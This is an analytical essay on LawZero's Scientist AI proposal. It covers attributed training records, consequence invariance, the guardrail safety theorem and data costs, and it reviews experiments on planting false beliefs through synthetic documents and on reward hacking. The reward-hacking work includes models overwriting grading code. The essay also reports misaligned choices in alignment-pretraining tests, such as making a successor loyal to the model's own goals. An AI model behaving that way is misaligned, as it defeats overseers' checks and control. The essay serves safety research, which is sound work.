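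However, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. The effect also depended on word order, disappearing when the alias came after the person's name. If contextualized training is similarly sensitive, seemingly trivial formatting choices could affect how well the predictor uses a record's source.

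Slocum and colleagues looked for this kind of trust in more realistic documents. They revised their synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The choice made no difference to how strongly the model believed the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

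In an informal follow-up to the work on denials, another experimenter attributed a false story to a known fiction author, or added a credible expert's statement that it was false. Both seemed to reduce the model's belief in the story much more than a plain denial of similar length. But the experiment tested only one claim, and the experimenter later attributed most of the difference to phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals in the label seemed to matter, so the model may just have learned to reject that particular story.

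The tags may have worked where the disclaimers didn't because Krasheninnikov and colleagues included training questions that the model could answer better by using the tags. The disclaimers used by Mayne and colleagues didn't help with any other training example, because none depended on whether Sheeran had won. Mayne and colleagues did try a small experiment that combined labelled documents about many claims with other documents that plainly described those claims as false. This could have taught the model what the labels meant, but the results were mixed or negative.

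Models also have trouble with unreliable sources in a prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise a topic using one reliable and one unreliable source, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. None kept it out of their summaries entirely. Those models are now old, but *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found a similar problem. It gave models a multiple-choice question with four options, and told them which answer an independent predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right.

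If the predictor is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its choice carries no information, because it picks option D with probability 0.25 whether or not D is correct. If it is right 0% of the time, a choice of D rules D out. Both models tested still moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They moved further when it was supposedly right 1% of the time than when it was supposedly right 5% of the time. A Scientist AI predictor would have to handle sources much better than this, both in training and when it reads new documents to answer a question.

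### What changes when the model predicts whole statements

All of the fine-tuning studies trained models to produce the words of a document. On a thousand-token document about Sheeran's medal, a model makes a thousand predictions, and none of them is about whether he really won it. This is how a model that treated the Vesuvius eruption as real and one that didn't could end up with the same loss.

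The Scientist AI predictor would instead assign probabilities to whole statements. "A website said that Sheeran won" and "Sheeran won" would be separate statements, and the Explainer would have to include the second when explaining the first. Giving both a high probability would conflict with reports of Lyles's victory, the official results and other evidence. The objective is supposed to penalise such conflicts, so the two solutions should no longer score the same. If training reached the posterior, a false claim in a labelled document would mislead the predictor only as far as the evidence justified.

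This difference is substantial, so the failure rates for ordinary models may not apply. But a better objective doesn't guarantee that training will fully minimize it. Bengio and colleagues rely on a shared representation to anchor the meaning of factual statements. That representation could also cause the model to believe claims it has only seen reported, if training that raises the probability of "a website said that Sheeran won" also raises the probability of "Sheeran won".

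The predictor can't avoid this by learning less about what people write. Bengio and colleagues say it should retain enough information to recover ordinary next-token predictions. One could recover these by asking, for each possible next token, how probable it is that the continuation begins with that token. The predictor would therefore still have to store a great deal of detail about false claims without treating them as true.

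Other evidence can correct a leak about a famous race, but it can do little to correct one about Brennan Holloway, because nothing else in the training data mentions him. Many claims about private lives, motives or minor historical events have the same problem, because communication acts are the only evidence for them.

It also isn't clear which kind of label a contextualized record most resembles. If the developers store a long web page as a single record, with its source and date at the top, it resembles the documents whose labels failed. If they store each claim in a sentence such as "the website said that Sheeran won", the attribution is as close to the claim as the denials that worked. But an attribution doesn't contradict the claim the way "did not win" does, so the success of those denials is weak evidence that attribution would work in the same position.

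Zero belief in attributed claims would also be the wrong goal, because a report from a reliable source should make a claim more probable. As with the laboratory and the manufacturer, the source matters, and a report from one that would make the claim whether or not it was true should change almost nothing.

The unpublished experiment with the paragraph suggests keeping communication acts in the context of a Scientist AI query, rather than in the statement whose probability the predictor has to estimate. If a communication act appears only in the context, the predictor uses the claim without being trained to produce it, which should create less pressure to store the claim as a belief. When the communication act is itself the statement to predict, that pressure may return. Bengio and colleagues don't describe the training algorithm in enough detail to tell how often each case would occur.

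### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Fine-tuning a language model on thousands of documents about a single claim differs from pretraining, the model's initial training. A great deal of pretraining text describes Hogwarts as if it existed, yet ordinary models still identify Harry Potter as fictional. This suggests that pretraining doesn't make models treat every repeated story as true.

One possible reason is that pretraining mixes false stories with text that depends on the truth. A model that believed Sheeran had won would be worse at predicting articles about Lyles, so training would counteract that belief. In another unpublished run, Mayne and colleagues mixed equal numbers of documents that supported a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence. They recalled that belief in the more egregious claims was near zero afterward. Harry Potter may be similar, because many documents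 explicitly discuss the books and films.

A model may also need a plausible fictional source to attribute a false claim to. In another informal experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about a magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When the model was asked about major events in the city that year, its reasoning often mentioned the earthquake and then dismissed it as fictional, sometimes attributing it to the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The documents didn't label the earthquake as fictional, and adding denials didn't noticeably increase this behaviour. The researchers later suspected that their learning rate had been too low, which could also explain why the belief was weak.

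Retracted scientific papers come closer to testing pretraining, because publishers usually leave the text online with a notice at the top. In some rough early tests by the same team, models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked a relevant question, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the study itself. This looks like a failure to apply the label, but the training data may also have included copies of the papers from before they were retracted.

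Bengio and colleagues intend to train their predictor from scratch instead of starting with a language model. This could help because the predictor would train on attributed records from the beginning, along with verified facts that make it useful to distinguish assertion from truth. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective, as an experiment that could provide evidence for the approach. Such a model might start with the bias that Mayne and colleagues found, so a failure could reflect its earlier training more than any defect in contextualization. Success despite that bias would be stronger evidence for the approach.

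### What a direct test would need

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed its papers on the Scientist AI design but no experiment on contextualized data. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's direct estimate of a probability agrees with the average it gets by considering the latent possibilities, as the Scientist AI predictor's estimates are supposed to. But it tests frontier models that have had no Scientist AI training, so its results can only provide a baseline.

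Bengio and colleagues propose testing a working system with minimal pairs, questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about somebody's claim. The documents about Sheeran and Holloway would suit this test. Researchers could train one model on the plain documents, another on contextualized versions, and a third on the contextualized versions with the Scientist AI objective. They could then ask each model whether Holloway is a dentist and whether anybody has said he is. Comparing the second and third models would show how much the objective adds beyond the labels.

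The test should also vary the reliability of the sources and include some true claims supported only by a trustworthy author. Otherwise a model could do well by rejecting every attributed claim. The researchers would need to repeat the questions after further training, because a model in the Vesuvius experiment gave the right answers for a while and then stopped.

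## Whether the predictor can still answer in an author's voice

The case that a Scientist AI predictor won't answer in an author's voice has three premises:

1. When somebody asks about the world in factual syntax, the correct answer is the posterior probability of the claim, so no author's wording is the target.
2. The predictor takes the question in that sense, and not as a question about what people say.
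3. Nothing else in training rewards an answer for advancing an author's aims.

If these premises hold and training gets close to its target, the answer depends only on the prior and the records. An ordinary language model doesn't satisfy the first premise, because it is always trained to predict the next piece of somebody's text.

If someone asks whether the author of the spring-water pamphlet would recommend the water for gout, the predictor should answer that this is very likely. The argument doesn't rule out this kind of quoting, and a guardrail needs it to predict what swindlers and AI agents will do.

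If someone asks whether the water cures gout, the first two premises rule out giving the author's belief as the answer, but they allow the predictor to agree with the author. If the pamphlet is the only record of the spring's temperature, the best estimate will be close to the pamphlet's figure. To tell agreement from imitation, a tester could add a record showing that the author invented other figures and check whether the estimate becomes less certain.

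Serving the author's aim is harder for a system that returns only probabilities. "What should I do about my toe?" is neither true nor false, so the predictor can't assign it a probability. Somebody has to turn it into statements such as "soaking the foot in this water will end the pain within a day". The predictor could still serve the owner by answering 0.3 where the evidence supports 0.02. The pamphlet's subtler method is to mention satisfied visitors and leave out doctors. That kind of selection is now possible mainly in the scaffold, the ordinary code that puts questions to the predictor and selects what to show the user.

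### Training that never rewards the effects of an answer

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the unintended goals of current models to two stages of training. In the first, models imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. In the second, developers reinforce whatever achieves a task or wins the approval of human raters, who often prefer flattery to the truth.

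Contextualization deals only with the first stage. Suppose developers trained a predictor on perfectly labelled records and then adjusted it according to users' ratings. If visitors to the spring preferred to hear that the water works, the predictor's probability for that claim would gradually rise, however carefully the developers had labelled the pamphlet.

The Scientist AI design therefore has a second rule, which LawZero calls consequence invariance. The training objective, the network's updates and the choice between its saved versions must not depend on what happens when people use its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this rule as the central part of the safety case.

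The rule wouldn't be enough without contextualization either. Ordinary next-token training on a fixed collection of documents doesn't reward a model for the effects of its output, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept that predicting human text doesn't in itself give a model goals. But the text it generates is often goal-directed, because it imitates people who were pursuing goals.

Even a reward for accuracy can give a predictor an aim if developers measure accuracy after releasing the forecasts. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both forecasts are correct once published. But under a standard scoring rule, the expected penalty is 0.29 bits for the calm forecast and 0.08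 bits for the alarming one, because the alarming one makes the outcome easier to predict. Training on those scores would therefore favour the forecast that causes a bank run.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training on records that already exist. Later events can join a larger dataset for a future predictor, but they can't reward the current one. The predictor also has to answer questions of the form "how likely is the bank to fail if the system announces q?" The scaffold then looks for a value that remains correct once announced:

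q = Q(the bank fails | the system announces q)

In the example, both 0.05 and 0.99 qualify. The scaffold must choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Somebody still chooses an outcome, but does so in code that people can read and audit. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

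Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. For every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the forecast influences the direction. A predictor that obeys this rule can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour steers it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They call the requirement strong and difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

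The rule also applies only to how developers train a predictor. If several companies build predictors and customers keep paying for the most agreeable one, the market selects predictors for the effects of their answers, even though no training run does.

### When a factual question becomes a question about opinion

The predictor might treat "the compound is toxic" as meaning "people say the compound is toxic". Its answer would then reflect the aims of whoever writes the most. In the earlier example, the compound was toxic with probability 0.68. The manufacturer's next statement would call it toxic with probability 0.04, and the laboratory's next report would do so with probability 0.64. If the manufacturer writes nine out of ten statements about the compound and the laboratory writes the rest, the chance that the next statement calls it toxic is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64, or about 0.10. A predictor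 that made this mistake would answer 0.10 instead of 0.68, and the manufacturer could lower the figure further by publishing more.

LawZero replies that the Explainer must always consider whether the claim is true, and that measurements, entailments and other evidence anchor what the claim means. Asking both questions should expose a crude failure, since the answers ought to be 0.68 and 0.10. It wouldn't expose a predictor that had learned to give informed opinion, because experts would also rate the compound as probably toxic. Of all the ways the predictor could still answer in an author's voice, this one has the most experimental support, because most labels in the study by Mayne and colleagues failed to stop ordinary models from absorbing the claims.

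Restricting how people phrase their questions would give only limited protection. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that a public version would be safe if users could ask only in "fact mode" and couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Fact mode controls the wording of a question but can't guarantee how the network interprets it. A strict ban on questions about agents would also block many ordinary forecasts, such as whether a minister will resign. The guardrail would need an exemption because it has to judge agents.

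### Rebuilding an imitator from the predictor

The predictor returns only probabilities, but a programmer could still use it to write, because it can also estimate how a text continues. A short program can start from the record "The spring's owner wrote: for gout I recommend", get the predictor's probability for each possible next token, pick one according to those probabilities, add it to the record, and repeat until it has written a new pamphlet.

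Bengio and colleagues present the recovery of next-token predictions (their Claim 4.9) as an advantage, because it means the new data format needn't make the predictor less capable. They describe this recovery as an engineering requirement that they haven't yet verified in practice. If they are right, any good Scientist AI predictor could also be used to build an imitator.

This doesn't refute the argument about factual questions, because the programmer asked for the owner's words and got them. The danger is that somebody will present those words as the system's own answer. People like fluent assistants, and a company could get one by starting a record with "A helpful assistant replied:" and running the same program. The result would be much like an ordinary language model before post-training, and would also answer as some author would.

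Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose its outputs by explicit, audited criteria. But "pick each token as often as this author would" is an explicit rule, and it would make the scaffold answer in the author's voice. The auditors would also have to reject rules that let the scaffold present an author's likely words as its own answer.

LawZero plans to build agents by another method. Bengio told Wiblin that one could ask the honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. These questions are about an action's effects, not what some author would do. The agent's aims would be ones its users and designers had stated. Something would still have to suggest the actions, and if that were an imitator, the agent's safety would depend on the predictor's ability to reject the bad ones.

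### An Explainer that writes as a character

The Explainer generates text, and it could learn to propose the statements that a salesman or a conspiracy theorist would make. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this, writing that the generating part may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator judges them, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

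For a perfect predictor, probability theory supports them. Whatever statement z the Explainer proposes,

Q(y) = Q(z) × Q(y | z) + Q(not z) × Q(y | not z)

so a slanted choice of z can't change the answer. An imperfect predictor may violate this equation. Suppose y is "the spring water relieves gout", and the Explainer proposes that many visitors reported relief. If the predictor gives that a probability of 0.9, and rates the water's chance of working at 0.3 if it is true and 0.05 if it isn't, the average is about 0.28. Now suppose the Explainer instead proposes that attacks of gout usually pass on their own. If the predictor gives that a probability of 0.95, and rates the water's chance at 0.05 if it is true and 0.2 if it isn't, the average is about 0.06. An Explainer that wrote like the spring's owner would consistently produce the higher figure.

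*Latent Coherence* makes the same point in general terms. If a predictor violates the equation, its answers depend on how somebody breaks up the question. Bengio and colleagues expect quick, direct estimates to be incoherent at times, which is one reason they added the Explainer. So the system relies most on the Explainer in the cases where a slanted one could do the most damage. Their training objective penalises violations of the equation, and the remaining risk depends on how many remain after training.

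A slanted Explainer could also mislead the people who inspect its statements, without changing the probability. A reader who sees a probability of 0.06 followed by five true statements about happy visitors may still travel to the spring. Checking each statement wouldn't reveal the problem, so developers would have to check whether the selection is fair.

### Strategic authors among the explanations

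Sometimes the best explanation of a set of records is that somebody wrote them to manipulate readers. Such an author's aims could then bias what the predictor infers to be true.

Leaving the strategic author out of the explanation can be worse, as the bottling company's arsenic log shows. Suppose there is a 30% prior chance that the spring is contaminated, and that contamination would make half of all monthly readings high. The company publishes twelve readings, all low. If the predictor assumes that the company publishes everything, the probability of contamination drops to about 0.01%, because a contaminated spring would be very unlikely to produce twelve low readings. If the predictor allows a 20% chance that the company publishes only the good months, the probability drops only to 8%. If the predictor is sure that the company publishes only the good months, the probability stays at 30%,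 because the log would look the same whether or not the spring was contaminated.

Here, modelling the company's aim protects the answer from being shaped by it. The Scientist AI design treats "the author is malicious" as one more statement with a probability. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, inferring that an author is malicious changes what the model itself writes.

Bengio and colleagues argue in an appendix that the posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, they expect that people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They also expect the system to be more careful in that case, because a predictor that assigns a high probability to a malicious agent's existence should also assign a high probability to the harm the agent would cause.

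This reply is convincing when the records contain signs of manipulation. A skilled manipulator leaves few signs, so the posterior will be wrong in the manipulator's favour, just as a careful human reader's conclusions would be.

An author could also tell the truth in every record up to the end of the dataset and lie afterwards, and the records can't rule this out. Bengio and colleagues require that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, and their prior favours short descriptions. A mechanism that includes a date for switching to lies takes longer to describe than honesty, so it should have a lower prior probability. But real people build up trust to exploit it later, so a good predictor shouldn't rule it out.

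### Coordinated errors and the safety theorem

So far, the posterior has been the standard for a correct answer. A real network only approximates the posterior, and its errors might form a pattern. For example, across thousands of answers, it might slightly underestimate the danger of everything that benefits one company. The 2026 safety theorem is about such patterns.

The designers first choose a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail gets two probabilities of H from the predictor, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. It converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount.

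A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with this guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. If A_safe is 0.1, for instance, the probability of H could rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000 without exceeding the limit.

Next, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, meaning that they are about equally far from the posterior overall. Two quantities describe the dangerous ones:

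- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, when the networks come from random initialisation.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Whichever band the trained predictor falls into, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad times the original share of dangerous predictors in that band. That share is at most R_shell, so the chance averaged over all bands is at most C_bad times R_shell. If at most one in a trillion predictors in each band is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it is reassuring only if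 separate arguments show that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many errors in the same direction. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would require it to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

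But errors in one network often have a common cause. If one predictor in 10,000 had learned that gradual flattery is harmless, that single mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁴. A modelled author is a plausible one. A network that can predict a tobacco company's spokesman has already learned what he would say on many questions about harm. If it sometimes used that knowledge to answer factual questions, its errors would be coordinated from the start. The paper's more detailed version of the bound allows for this, since its estimate of rarity fails if harmful errors lie along directions in which many predictors with similar loss differ.

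Bengio and colleagues can answer that training must give questions about harm a guaranteed share of its weight. If a predictor answered these questions as the spokesman would, its loss should be higher, and training should correct it. This works well for tobacco, where hospital records and many other sources contradict the spokesman, but less well for a new product about which the company has written nearly everything.

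The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for causing H, so it does not directly favour the few that would. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if they shared some other feature that training favours. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether quantities such as gradients and residual errors can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors among predictors with similar loss. They also propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly.

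The safety case also requires that withholding an answer be the cautious choice, which isn't always true in an emergency, and that the ideal posterior stay within the limit when used with the same guardrail. The safety case doesn't cover harm from misuse, honest mistakes, agents built around the predictor, or several predictors interacting. Danger is measured by the posterior's own estimate of what would happen, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

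Even if all its conditions are met, the theorem only limits the chance that the predictor speaks in an author's voice strongly and consistently enough to cause a disaster despite the guardrail. The predictor could still answer in an author's voice by, for example, wrongly endorsing the spring water for gout, because that mistake doesn't bring about H.

### The psychologist and the sociopath

Bengio compared the Scientist AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one, and contrasted the psychologist with an actor trained to imitate or please people. The comparison shows that a mind can model someone's aims in detail without adopting them, so understanding a manipulator does not require becoming one.

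The comparison with a psychologist who studies sociopaths is weaker evidence about what a particular kind of training will produce. A psychologist had a character long before meeting any sociopaths, and has personal reasons not to behave like them. The predictor is supposed to have no aims of its own, so it has no character to fall back on if its model of somebody else starts to influence its answers. It also learns nearly everything it knows about people from their words, whereas a psychologist has grown up among them. A psychologist who understands manipulation could also use it, and the predictor retains a similar ability, because anyone who can recover next-token predictions from it can have it write a manipulator's next letter.

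In his interview with Bengio, Wiblin compared the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. This comparison leaves out the psychologist's character, so it avoids the first difficulty. But a language model, unlike a weather model, produces the same kind of thing it predicts, so predicting a threat and making one can produce identical words. The Scientist AI design separates the prediction from the threat by returning a number, since "The probability that he will threaten her is 0.8" isn't a threat. This change of output supports the comparison more than any likeness between a neural network and a scientist does.

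### When a description changes conduct

Several experiments have found that language models take on behaviour they have only read about, which is what the psychologist is supposed to avoid. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest of these experiments, which fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training data had no examples of Pangolin's answers, and the test questions didn't mention German, but models still learned to reply in German when prompted to answer as Pangolin.

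This happened only when the training data included paraphrases. Accuracy was about zero when each description was repeated exactly, but the models succeeded when trained on up to 300 wordings of it, and larger models did better. They partly succeeded even when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required combining two facts from training. When two sources disagreed about a chatbot, the models learned to favour the more reliable one, although Berglund and colleagues tested this only for recalling descriptions, not for acting on them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that the link also works in the other direction, with models fine-tuned to choose risky options sometimes able to describe themselves as risky.

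In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task while violating the intent behind it. They generated one set of documents about a fictional world in which Anthropic's assistant Claude constantly does this, and another about a world in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In the largest model of their main series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. One other model in the series didn't get worse after training on the first set, and the researchers don't know why.

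Realistic post-training removed most of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the code that graded the model's work, and weakened the rest. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They used a very large volume of documents, all placed at the end of pretraining, which probably made the effect stronger than in ordinary training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added such documents throughout the training of new models with 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of one model's training text described AI systems behaving badly, and about 1% of another's described them behaving well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

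| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, whereas the effect of descriptions of bad behaviour was small and did not carry over. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI even made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

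The test used by Tice and colleagues measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose. The difference between predicting a choice and making one matters a great deal for the Scientist AI predictor, but hardly at all for a language model that, once deployed as the assistant, does what it predicts the assistant would do. If somebody asks the predictor how likely an AI assistant is to favour its own goals, documents about AI behaviour are relevant evidence and should change the answer. A guardrail given documents about reward hacking should predict more of it from the agents it monitors.

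The German replies and the overwritten grading code don't carry over directly, because a system that returns probabilities can't produce either. They would if somebody rebuilt a text generator from the predictor and had it write as an assistant.

In a more relevant test, Hu and colleagues gave models a user's political background followed by a question with two possible answers, and measured the probability of the answer that matched the user's politics. In some versions, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. After some kinds of post-training, the documents about reward hacking still made the matching answer more probable, so a description can shift a probability directly. But the sample question was which statement came closest to the model's own view, so the probability measured what the assistant would say, not whether a claim about the world was true.

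None of these experiments tested whether reading about a biased AI changes the probability a model gives to an unrelated fact. It shouldn't if the predictor is ideal. A report that Pangolin answers in German is evidence about Pangolin's next reply, but not about tomorrow's weather. A report that the Scientist AI underestimates chemical risks should change predictions of what the system will announce, without changing the probability that a compound is toxic. The design treats the system's announcements as events in the world, separate from the facts they describe.

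A trained network might still confuse what an author asserts with what is true, and the predictor's data will probably include a good deal of writing about the Scientist AI itself. Developers could test for this confusion by training two copies on the same scientific records, adding attributed reports that the Scientist AI plays down chemical risks to one copy's data and reports that it exaggerates them to the other's. If the network keeps assertion and truth separate, both copies should give the same probability that a given compound is toxic, but different probabilities for what the Scientist AI will say about it.

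## What the separation costs in data, training and inference

Developers can train an ordinary language model on the text of web pages alone. To train a Scientist AI predictor on the same pages, they first have to work out where each text came from and which parts of it make claims. Training then has to fit unobserved statements as well as observed records. After training, one careful answer can take hundreds of runs of the network. LawZero hasn't published figures for the extra data work or computation, so readers can only estimate them from the design.

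### Sources, dates and verified facts

A communication act is supposed to come with a named agent, a source, a venue and a timestamp. A web crawl, which downloads pages in bulk, reliably supplies only each page's address and download date. Many forum posts have no real name, and an article from 2019 that another site copied in 2023 may carry only the later date.

A labeller can stay truthful by recording only that the crawl found this text at this address on this day. But missing dates still do some harm, because Bengio and colleagues restrict the predictor's causal models to those in which nothing causes an earlier event. Suppose three people repeated a laboratory's report in 2020, and the only surviving copy of the report is dated 2023. The predictor can't model their posts as copies of that record. Unless it infers an earlier version that nobody recorded, it will wrongly treat the posts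 as independent evidence.

Splitting a text into statements is also harder than cutting it at the full stops, because a sentence can depend on earlier ones. "It works within a day" means little without the earlier sentence that mentions the spring water. The labeller can quote the sentence with the surrounding passage, which makes every record longer, or rewrite it to stand alone, which risks misreading it.

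Verified facts are easy to get in some fields. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called computer programs the most important source, because anyone can run a program and see what it outputs. Another source is proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AI companies already use both kinds of data to teach models to reason. Bengio thought that scientific observations might need their own syntax, since measurements are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. None of these sources covers much of history or psychology, and developers would have to search separately for facts that experts got wrong.

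People have to check the stock of facts. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen facts and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. At ten minutes per fact, this takes 500 hours. But a stock of a million facts could still contain nearly a thousand falsehoods. To be equally confident that it contains fewer than ten, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 facts and find no mistakes, which would take 50,000 hours.

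Bengio told Wiblin that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. An exact Bayesian reasoner would have to treat each false record as certain, but a real network may tolerate errors better. In the 2026 paper, the trained predictor's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, so a false record that conflicts with a lot of other evidence might get an intermediate probability. Developers could measure this tolerance by planting known errors in the data for a small training run.

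### The price of a relabelling run

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token it reads or writes, and roughly six during training. Some models use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count.

As an illustration, suppose developers want to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The cost of relabelling the corpus first depends mostly on the size of the model that does it:

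| Who relabels the 10 trillion tokens | Operations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-billion-parameter model that adds only labels, equal to 5% of the text | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3% |
| The same model, rewriting the whole corpus | 3.2 × 10²³ | 5% |
| The same model, with a 100-billion-parameter model redoing the hardest tenth | 7.2 × 10²³ | 12% |
| A 100-billion-parameter model, rewriting the whole corpus | 4 × 10²⁴ | 67% |

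These figures leave out failed attempts and second opinions. They also understate the time needed, since a model usually writes more slowly than it reads on the same hardware. But developers can reuse a relabelled corpus for many training runs.

A small relabeller needs so little compute that this is unlikely to decide whether anyone tries the method. Its mistakes matter more than the compute it uses. Irony, fiction and second-hand reports are difficult to label, and a small model will get more of them wrong. It would make sense to use more compute on passages that might become verified facts, where mistakes do the most damage, and to use the small model for the rest.

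The labels also lengthen the corpus, and training on the extra text can cost more than producing the labels. Adding a 30-token source to each 1,000-token document lengthens the corpus by 3%, but adding it to each 30-token sentence doubles the corpus and roughly doubles the compute needed for training. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, labels around a document or a sentence mostly failed, while denials inside the sentence worked. If attribution behaves the same way, developers may need to put a source inside each sentence. They could shorten these additions by replacing each full source with a brief code.

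### Source labels in ordinary pretraining

Labels may offset some of the work they add by making training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a method called MeCo, which puts information such as the web address in front of each training document. Near the end of training, MeCo drops the addresses so the finished model can work without them. The method sped up pretraining by up to 33% with almost no extra computation. Putting a suitable address in the prompt also improved the finished model's performance and reduced harmful output. The researchers had the resources to run each experiment only once, and they don't know why the method helps.

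A 33% speedup saves at least a quarter of the training computation. In the example above, that is 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times what the small relabeller needs to rewrite the corpus. However, MeCo's gain comes from addresses that the crawl already supplies. The result is not evidence that splitting the text into statements, or separating facts from claims, would speed up training further.

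Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text generated by context-free grammars, which are rules for building sentences from smaller parts, so the researchers fully controlled both the labels and the hidden properties they described. Models trained with labels became worse at inferring those properties from limited text, probably because a model that is always given the writer's identity gets little practice at inferring it.

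For a Scientist AI predictor, this would matter most when the source is missing, as with an anonymous post. Dropping the labels at the end of training, as MeCo does, would break LawZero's rule that the predictor trains only on contextualized data. Developers could instead keep the records attributed and replace some names with "an unidentified author". The predictor would then practice inferring authors, and every record would still be true.

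### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Other researchers have tried adding latent variables to ordinary pretraining. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) starts from the idea that a written text is a compressed record of its author's thinking. A textbook, for example, may give an equation and its solution but skip the author's intermediate steps. The researchers had a language model write out the missing thoughts, then trained a model on the text and the thoughts together. They report that adding the thoughts helped the model learn more from the same text.

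In the first experiments, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, supplied the thoughts. The researchers found that a model trained this way gets better at inferring thoughts, so it can improve its own training data after a little initial help. This resembles Dawid and Skene's procedure, in which each round of estimates improves the next.

The result supports Bengio's view that explaining a text can teach a network more than continuing it does. But someone has to generate the thoughts, and the model has to train on them. If they are as long as the original text, each pass through the corpus takes twice as much computation. This is worthwhile when developers are short of text rather than processors.

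It is weaker evidence about truth variables, because a latent thought only has to help predict the text. "The owner believes that the water cures gout" and "the water cures gout" both help predict the next words of the spring-water pamphlet, so the method rewards either one. The Scientist AI predictor, however, has to give the second statement a probability that also fits the hospital records.

### Starting from scratch

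LawZero could save most of the training cost by starting with an existing language model, but in their 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the version with guarantees. They want the predictor to learn what factual syntax means from a large contextualized dataset. An existing model has already learned to treat factual-looking sentences as things people write, and it might keep some of that meaning after further training.

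The safety theorem gives another reason, because its bound depends on how rare dangerous predictors are at the start of training. Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network would be incredibly unlikely to achieve. A random network can't carry out a long deception, but a language model has already learned to predict how deceivers write, so we can't assume dangerous predictors are as rare when training starts from one. The theorem's formula would still hold, but its main input would be unknown.

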